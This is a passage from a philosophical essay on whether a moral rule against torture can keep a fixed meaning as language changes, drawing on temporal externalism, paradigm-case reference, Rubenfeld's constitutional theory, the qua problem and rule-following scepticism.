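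In a real example, naturalists introduced "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a kind of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking kind further south. They then found that the two interbreed and gradually shade into each other. If they had explored the region in between first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Jackman concludes that what the name meant in 1820 depended partly on the order of later expeditions.

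Later usage can settle what a word meant earlier only if the new reading preserves enough of the beliefs and applications to which earlier speakers were most firmly attached, and no rival reading preserves significantly more. English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes. The word's meaning has since changed, so the narrower later use doesn't show that they were wrong to call boys girls.

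Suppose a community's beliefs about torture divide as Anna's ten beliefs did. At first the broad reading makes many more of them true, so the narrow one probably preserves too few. After one revision the two readings make almost the same number true, and both may be available. If the community later settles on the narrow reading for reasons that seem good, the rule Anna adopted after that first revision will turn out never to have forbidden waterboarding. Strictly speaking, the rule's content won't have changed, but Anna couldn't have known what it was, because it depended on what people would say after she adopted it. A more drastic redefinition would count as a change of meaning, and her original rule would keep its old content. Temporal externalism therefore protects what she originally meant better against a drastic redefinition than against a modest one.

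The community might also split, with lawyers settling on the narrow reading and everyone else on the broad one. Jackman accepts that neither group could then say what their predecessors had meant, and that the earlier meaning would be indeterminate. There might then be no fact about whether Anna's original rule forbade waterboarding.

Brown objects that people don't treat evidence about future usage as relevant to what they mean now. If linguists in 1820 had predicted that "Grant's zebra" would come to cover more kinds of zebra, naturalists would have expected a change of meaning rather than a correction. Jackman agrees about this case, because the change would be drift without reasons. But if he learned that in three years scientists would no longer call a certain substance a protein, he would probably conclude that it isn't one now. That seems right about proteins but is less convincing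 about torture, since Anna might suspect that people in the future had become callous rather than better informed. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* defends the view only for some natural kind terms, and "torture" probably isn't one.

### A continuous tradition of use

Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, offer an alternative to the traditional account of what keeps a concept the same. On the traditional account, which they call the matching model, two thoughts share a concept only if the thinkers have exactly the same criterion for what the concept refers to. Adding deference to the criterion doesn't make concepts more stable, because if Anna's criterion for torture includes trusting certain experts, she acquires a new concept whenever she changes her mind about whom to trust.

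On their alternative, the binding model, sharing a concept is more like belonging to the same family, because it depends on a causal and historical connection between thoughts. Memory connects Anna's present thoughts about torture to her earlier ones, and conversation connects them to other people's. When she reasons with the word, she doesn't first have to check that she is still on the same subject, because her thoughts already seem to her to be about one thing. Schroeter and Schroeter treat these connected uses as a single tradition and usually assign one reference to the whole tradition, not a separate one to each person's use at each moment.

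This would protect the torture rule considerably. Anna could change all her criteria for torture and still have the same concept, and a few years of narrow usage would matter little in a tradition that goes back centuries. If she moved to the country with the stricter definition, her new neighbours would probably share her tradition of usage, since they speak English too. She and they would then normally use "torture" to refer to the same thing, and her colleague would be wrong about waterboarding.

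But Schroeter and Schroeter concede that the presumption of a single reference can fail. They accept that "Madagascar" changed its reference within a continuous tradition, and that Peter's "water" does too, so they add the condition that nothing defeats the presumption. They say that any such model still has to explain when the presumption fails. Until someone explains this, Anna can't tell how long her community could misuse "torture" before the word came to refer to something narrower.

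Sinhababu also uses Grim Arc against an earlier version of their account, on which a concept's content depends on the attitudes, practices and surroundings of the whole tradition. If most of that tradition turned out to be cruel, cruel moral claims might be true on this account. A later proposal about legal concepts, which Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh make in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, may help. They argue that a concept's content depends on what would best serve the core purposes of the practice in which people use it. If people talk about torture mainly to mark treatment that nobody should inflict, a definition that leaves out waterboarding serves that purpose badly, however many people adopt it. But someone has to say what the practice is for, and the lawyers who wrote the 2002 memo would probably have answered differently from the prisoners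 whom interrogators waterboarded.

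## Fixing a rule by its clearest cases

Anna could avoid arguing about what "torture" means, or what the word is for, by tying her rule to particular acts. She might say, "Never do anything of the same kind as what those soldiers did to that captive." She could then change her whole theory of torture without changing the rule, because the rule wouldn't mention torture. This is paradigm-based reference, which uses sample cases instead of a description to fix what a word or rule picks out.

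### From samples to a rule

Anna chooses a few acts that she is as sure of as she is of anything. She then declares that her rule covers those acts and all others of the same kind. When a new case comes up, she asks whether it belongs to that kind. Her beliefs about the samples when she chose them don't settle the answer.

Anna is copying Kripke and Putnam's account of words like "water" and "gold", on which people could refer to a substance through samples long before anyone knew what it was made of. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes Kripke's remark that the original concept of a cat is "that kind of thing, where the kind can be identified by paradigmatic instances". Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, people should conclude that cats aren't animals, not that there are no cats. Likewise,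 Anna could be wrong about what her samples have in common and still forbid the same acts.

### Persons like that

The most developed moral theory of this sort uses people as its samples. Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, proposes that good persons are "persons like that", where "that" points to someone such as Confucius or Saint Francis of Assisi. People pick out these exemplars by admiring them, and they learn whom to admire largely from stories. Just as people could pick out gold without knowing what it was made of, they can pick out exemplars without knowing what makes them good. Biographies and psychological research may eventually reveal this.

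Zagzebski defines other moral notions in terms of exemplars. A virtue is a trait we admire in an exemplar, and a duty is something an exemplar would feel compelled to do and would feel guilty for not doing. So Anna has a duty not to burn a captive for amusement if an exemplar in her place would feel compelled to refrain.

People can be wrong about whether a particular person is an exemplar, just as they can be wrong about whether a particular nugget is gold. But Zagzebski admits that moral samples are riskier than samples of water. People can't be wrong that most of what they call water is water, whereas a whole community might admire people so bad that its concept of the good was mistaken. Her theory therefore relies on admiration being generally trustworthy once people have reflected on it and listened to critics.

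Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, asks how admiration could support our moral practices if we already need moral concepts to identify the exemplars. People admire one another for many reasons, and a young guard may admire an older one for his ruthlessness. If Anna has to decide which admiration is the moral kind, her other moral beliefs will influence her choice of samples. *Moral Exemplarity*, a critique of Zagzebski's theory of language, finds related problems in her account of social and ethical revolutions, after which people see different individuals as exemplars. Prospect's *Are moral philosophers forming their theories back to front?* concedes that exemplars differ from one another. This makes it harder to say what they share than what samples of water share.

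The theory also gives a central role to contempt, which Birondo (2017), in a review of Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, describes as the opposite of admiration. Contempt is a poor guide for Anna if she wants a prohibition that forbids whatever contemptible people do, because the captive who most needs her rule belongs to a group that everyone around him despises.

Anna can use acts as samples instead. Zagzebski accepts that there are exemplary acts, but doubts that a few of them would help anyone build a comprehensive moral theory. Anna wants only one rule, so that doubt needn't worry her.

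### Paradigm cases in constitutional law

American judges may already work with sample acts. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld has argued since the 1990s that they should read the Constitution through its paradigm cases, the abuses people most wanted to end when they fought for a right. In *Reading the Constitution as spoken*, he suggests that judges owe the greatest deference to what those people meant to prohibit, and little or none to what they assumed would still be allowed.

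Powell (2006), reviewing Rubenfeld's book *Revolution by Judiciary*, uses free speech as an example. Early Americans understood the First Amendment to forbid censorship and prosecutions for seditious libel, which means criticising the government, and courts have built their doctrine around those cases. Early Americans didn't think the amendment protected blasphemers, but the Supreme Court long ago stopped treating that as a limit. The Fourteenth Amendment's central purpose was to outlaw the black codes, laws Southern states passed after the Civil War to restrict former slaves' freedom. The people who ratified it didn't expect it to end school segregation, but under Rubenfeld's method the Court was free to decide in *Brown v. Board of Education* that it did, though it would not be free to uphold a new black code.

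A moral rule could work in the same lopsided way. Anna could extend her rule to dogs, even if she had once been certain that it didn't cover them, but she could never decide that it allowed soldiers to burn a captive for amusement. Rubenfeld's model suits a moral fixed point better than the comparison with gold does, because chemists would throw out one of the first samples of gold if it turned out to be fool's gold, while Rubenfeld doesn't let judges discover that a paradigm case was never an abuse.

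Judges can still break the rule. Powell thinks the Supreme Court has seldom or never rejected a paradigm case, but in 1934 it upheld what was arguably just the kind of law that the Constitution's ban on impairing contracts existed to prevent. In *Reply to Commentators*, Rubenfeld (2006) repeats his view that if the decision rejected a paradigm case, it was wrong and the Court should overturn it.

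In the same reply, Rubenfeld explains why he doesn't rely on the words alone. Robert Bork, a prominent conservative judge, had defended *Brown* by arguing that the Fourteenth Amendment promises equality, and that segregation is inconsistent with equality whether or not the amendment's authors realised this. Rubenfeld answers that a Marxist judge could say the same about private property. Without the historical cases, a word like "equality" can support almost any conclusion, and Anna has already seen how much she can stretch the meaning of "innocent".

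But the cases don't determine a single principle either. Rubenfeld grants that more than one principle usually fits them, so five justices can "redetermine the basic meaning of the paradigm cases". The black codes, for example, classified people by race and also kept one race down. If the abuse was the classification, the Fourteenth Amendment seems to forbid affirmative action, but if the abuse was keeping people down, the amendment may well allow it.

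### One sample, many kinds

Philosophers of language call this difficulty the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as". Reinikainen quotes Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who illustrate it with the echidna, a spiny, egg-laying animal. Someone who points at an echidna and says "that kind of thing" is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Pointing doesn't show which of these kinds she means to name.

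The usual solution is to add a description. If the speaker is thinking "that species of animal", she has named echidnas and not vertebrates. But then her success depends on a true belief. If she had named cats as a species of animal and they turned out to be demons, her word "cat" would refer to nothing.

Reinikainen objects that the description needs an explanation of its own. Someone who uses "animal species" to say what she is naming must already be able to refer to animal species, and if that takes another description, that description needs explaining too. Children also learn "dog" before "animal", which suggests that people can name the narrower kind without first describing it as part of the wider one.

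The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the need for such beliefs pushed causal theories of reference towards molecularism. The same happens to Anna's rule. "Acts of the same kind" might mean the same kind of injury, of cruelty or of crime, and she has to rely on another word to say which. She adopted samples so that the rest of her beliefs wouldn't matter, but some of those beliefs now help to determine what the samples are samples of. This doesn't make her a holist, because she may need only one or two beliefs about the relevant kind. If the words in those beliefs keep their meanings, her beliefs about elephants and bus timetables still make no difference.

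### Three kinds that fit the same samples

Even one such belief can make a large difference. Suppose Anna's samples are burning a captive and maiming a child, both for amusement. At least three kinds of act include both of them:

- causing a person severe suffering
- seriously injuring the body of any sentient creature, meaning any creature that can feel
- enjoying one's domination of a helpless creature

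She then considers three new acts, again all done for amusement. Guards blindfold a prisoner and pretend to shoot him, which terrifies him but leaves him unhurt. They burn a tied-up dog. They make a prisoner crawl and bark, which embarrasses him but causes no severe pain or distress.

| Act, done for amusement | Severe suffering of a person | Serious bodily injury to a sentient creature | Enjoyed domination of a helpless creature |
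|---|---|---|---|
| Burning a captive (sample) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Maiming a child (sample) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mock execution | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Burning a dog | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Humiliation without severe pain | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Three people could therefore choose the same samples, agree on every fact about all five acts, and still disagree about what their rule forbids. One person's reading could also change over time. If Anna first thinks the samples are about suffering and later thinks they are about injury, her rule stops protecting prisoners from mock executions. She wouldn't notice the change by rereading her samples, because they fit both readings equally well.

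### Rules that fit every past case

Wittgenstein raised a more general form of this problem. A teacher who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 may want the pupil to continue with 12, but adding 2 is only one of many rules that produce those five numbers. In 1982, Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into an argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out.

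Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus". Quus gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 in every other case. The suggestion is crazy, but it fits all her past sums. She might reply that she was following a general instruction she learned at school, but the sceptic can interpret that instruction just as strangely. He concludes that there is no fact about what she means by "plus", or about what anyone means by anything.

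The same argument applies to Anna. Suppose "quorture" applies to every act of torture until the end of this year, and after that only to burning people. Everything she has condemned as torture was also quorture. Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, observes that if someone means plus by "+", there are "literally no end of truths" about how she ought to apply it. Anna's rule must also cover an unlimited number of possible acts, but she has only a handful of examples.

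Martin Kusch has used the qua problem to defend the sceptic with a dilemma, which Douglas (2018) explains in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*. If a person names something without a description, nothing determines which kind she has named. If she adds a description, the sceptic can reinterpret its words. Douglas replies that a community accepts some uses of a word and rejects others, that these standards depend on the history of the word's use, and that they also apply to the words in the description. If someone answered 5 and said that this was what "plus" had always meant, the community would reject the claim.

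Douglas's reply deals with quorture fairly well, since no community uses a word like that. But it doesn't help Anna decide whether the point of the samples is suffering, injury or domination, because a competent speaker could defend any of these. Readings that sensible people actually hold are a bigger problem for her than the sceptic's argument, which isn't a special threat to moral fixed points because it would undermine arithmetic just as much.

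### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule may also have gaps where no reading gives an answer. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most of our concepts of things in the world have what he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a cat next door that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. One could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and past use of "cat" makes neither answer correct.

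Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. People can make "tall" more precise by agreeing on a minimum height, but they can't settle a case they haven't thought of. For example, until doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child, so nobody had needed to decide which of them the word "mother" applied to.

"Torture" may have similar gaps. Imagine a drug that gives a prisoner a lifelong memory of being burned, just like the memory of a real burning, although nobody has burned him and he has never been in pain. Guards who gave him the drug for fun would have done something horrible. But it isn't clear that they would have done the same kind of thing as the soldiers in Anna's sample, because in every case she has met, people who remembered being burned had been burned.

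Schloeder argues in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that even the names of the elements have such gaps, though defenders of Kripke and Putnam often reply that science will find the boundaries of natural kinds. The main evidence is the discovery of isotopes, atoms of the same atomic number but different weights. If the first samples of an element had fixed what its name applied to, there would have been a right answer about whether the name covered each isotope, and Schloeder thinks there was none. Shapiro and Roberts add that the right way to classify things depends on the purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, for example, while biologists group them with oranges. If samples leave gaps in what the names of the elements apply to, they will hardly fix what "cruelty" applies to any better, because people classify acts of cruelty for many more purposes.

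When an unexpected case arises, people can decide it either way, let the word have two senses, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother". Each of these choices adds to the rule. Waismann's critics think he obscured this. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that he didn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Anna could make a mistake by allowing the drug if her rule already covers it and she doesn't realise. If nothing settles whether it does, she can't be wrong about what the rule covers, but she also can't claim to be only applying it.

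### Narrowing the choice

Some philosophers think the world does more to determine what a word refers to than the qua problem suggests. Reinikainen argues that a sample can pick out one kind without a description if a single property explains most of what the speaker notices about the sample. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and charm, whereas being a mammal explains much less, so "cat" refers to cats. If the speaker points at many different species, what she notices about them may be best explained by their being animals, in which case her word will refer to animals.

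The proposal is persuasive for cats, but Anna's samples don't have such a simple structure. When the soldiers burn the captive, she notices his screams, his burns, the ropes and the soldiers' laughter, and no one property explains most of these. His suffering explains the screams, his injuries explain the burns, and the soldiers' enjoyment of their power over him explains the laughter. Reinikainen defends the proposal mainly for observable natural kinds, and accepts that some samples have no suitable property in common. For example, the people courts condemned as witches were merely unlucky, so "witch" refers to nobody.

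But a kind need not have a single essence. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, holds that many social kinds and kinds made up of a cluster of properties behave enough like natural kinds for the same theory of reference to apply. Perhaps cruelty of the sort in Anna's samples is a cluster of pain, terror, injury and helplessness. Burning a dog would then belong to the kind because it has all four properties. Crawling and barking probably wouldn't, because it involves only helplessness. A mock execution has two of the four, and someone would still have to say whether two are enough.

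Anna might do better with a moral kind. She could say that her rule covers whatever is wrong for the same reason as the samples, and hope that this kind attracts reference more strongly than its rivals do, as reference magnetists believe. But burning a captive is probably wrong for several reasons, because it hurts him, damages his body and treats him as a toy. If any one of these would be enough to make it wrong, "the same reason" doesn't pick out a single kind. She would again have to use her moral beliefs, this time to decide which reasons matter.

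She can also choose her samples more carefully. If she adds the mock execution, she rules out the reading on which the rule is about bodily injury. If she adds burning a dog, she rules out the reading on which it is about the suffering of persons. That leaves the reading on which it is about domination, which also forbids making a prisoner crawl. She may think that making a prisoner crawl is wrong but belongs under a different rule. In that case she needs a foil, an act that the rule does not cover. Schloeder quotes a theory by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher on which people fix the reference of a natural kind term with a range of samples, a range of foils and some descriptions. The term then refers to things with an inner constitution that none of the foils has and that helps to explain the described properties in all the samples.

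With humiliation as a foil, none of Anna's three readings fits, so she needs another. Causing severe suffering to *any* sentient creature would fit, since it covers both original samples, the mock execution and the dog, but not the crawling prisoner. Samples and foils can therefore help someone correct a reading as well as choose between readings. But to pick them, Anna had to decide whether dogs and mock executions belonged, and those were two of the questions she had hoped the samples would answer.

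Cases also cannot extend a rule to new practices by themselves. Suppose her samples and foils leave ten practices undecided. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort them into forbidden and permitted, all consistent with her verdicts so far. Each further verdict halves the number, so she reaches a single answer only by deciding all ten cases herself. To infer a new verdict from old ones, she must already regard some kinds as more reasonable than others. Most people do, and they often agree on which, so examples work well in teaching. But that agreement comes from shared beliefs and habits, which a community can lose.

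### What the samples still settle

None of these objections gives Anna a reason to allow what the soldiers did. A kind counts as a candidate only if it includes the samples, so her rule forbids the samples on every reading, and she never has to know which reading is correct. If she treats the samples as Rubenfeld treats paradigm cases and refuses to discard any, she can revise her theories of pain, guilt and animals as much as she likes without removing a sample.

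This is harder than it sounds, because the soldiers' act is over and a rule can't prevent it. Anna wants to forbid repetitions, and no repetition is exactly the same. The next captive may be taller, and the next soldiers may use petrol instead of coals. She therefore has to treat each sample as an example of a narrow type of act, such as burning a captive for amusement, and this brings back a description, though a modest one. "Burning" is much harder to reinterpret than "torture", and people who disagree about almost everything else can usually agree on whether someone is being burned.

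The drawback is that only a small part of the rule is secure. That part forbids burning a captive or maiming a child, but guards could stage mock executions for amusement without breaking it. Anna can extend the protection by adding samples as she becomes sure of them. Rubenfeld allows something similar, since he thinks *Brown* has become a paradigm case of what equal protection requires. He gives these later cases almost the same standing as the original ones, though the Court may undo them for compelling reasons.

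### Samples that survive only in records

Anna may have seen what the soldiers did, but her grandchildren will have to read about it. Zagzebski's theory relies on stories to spread the ability to recognise exemplars, so storytellers have a lot of influence over what counts as good.

Constitutional lawyers face the same difficulty with cases two centuries old. Denning, in a review also called *Revolution by Judiciary*, objects that Rubenfeld gives no criteria for identifying the historic paradigm cases or for interpreting them correctly. Powell is less worried, because a judge needs to know far less history to use this method than to recover everything a text originally meant. A judge can more easily establish that the Fourteenth Amendment outlawed the black codes than settle what else its framers had in mind. This defence is good for a famous, well-documented abuse, but weaker for the case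 of an obscure captive whose only chronicler was one of the soldiers.

A record's wording affects how easily later readers can redescribe the act. If the writer records only that soldiers tortured an innocent man, readers will understand "tortured" and "innocent" in whatever sense the words have by then. If the writer calls it "harsh treatment", readers may not recognise the case as a sample. A record of what the soldiers did to his hands, how long it took and what they joked about will keep its meaning better, because words like "hand" and "fire" depend less on anyone's moral theory.

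The captive's innocence is harder to preserve in this way. A chronicler can write that he had been mending a fence that morning and that nobody had accused him. A reader who believes in inherited guilt could accept every word and still conclude that he was guilty because of the group he belonged to. She might then discard the case, as a chemist discards fool's gold. But if she has promised to keep the case whatever she comes to believe about it, she must accept that her rule forbids burning a man she considers guilty. Her false belief would then lead her to think that the rule protects more people than Anna had supposed.
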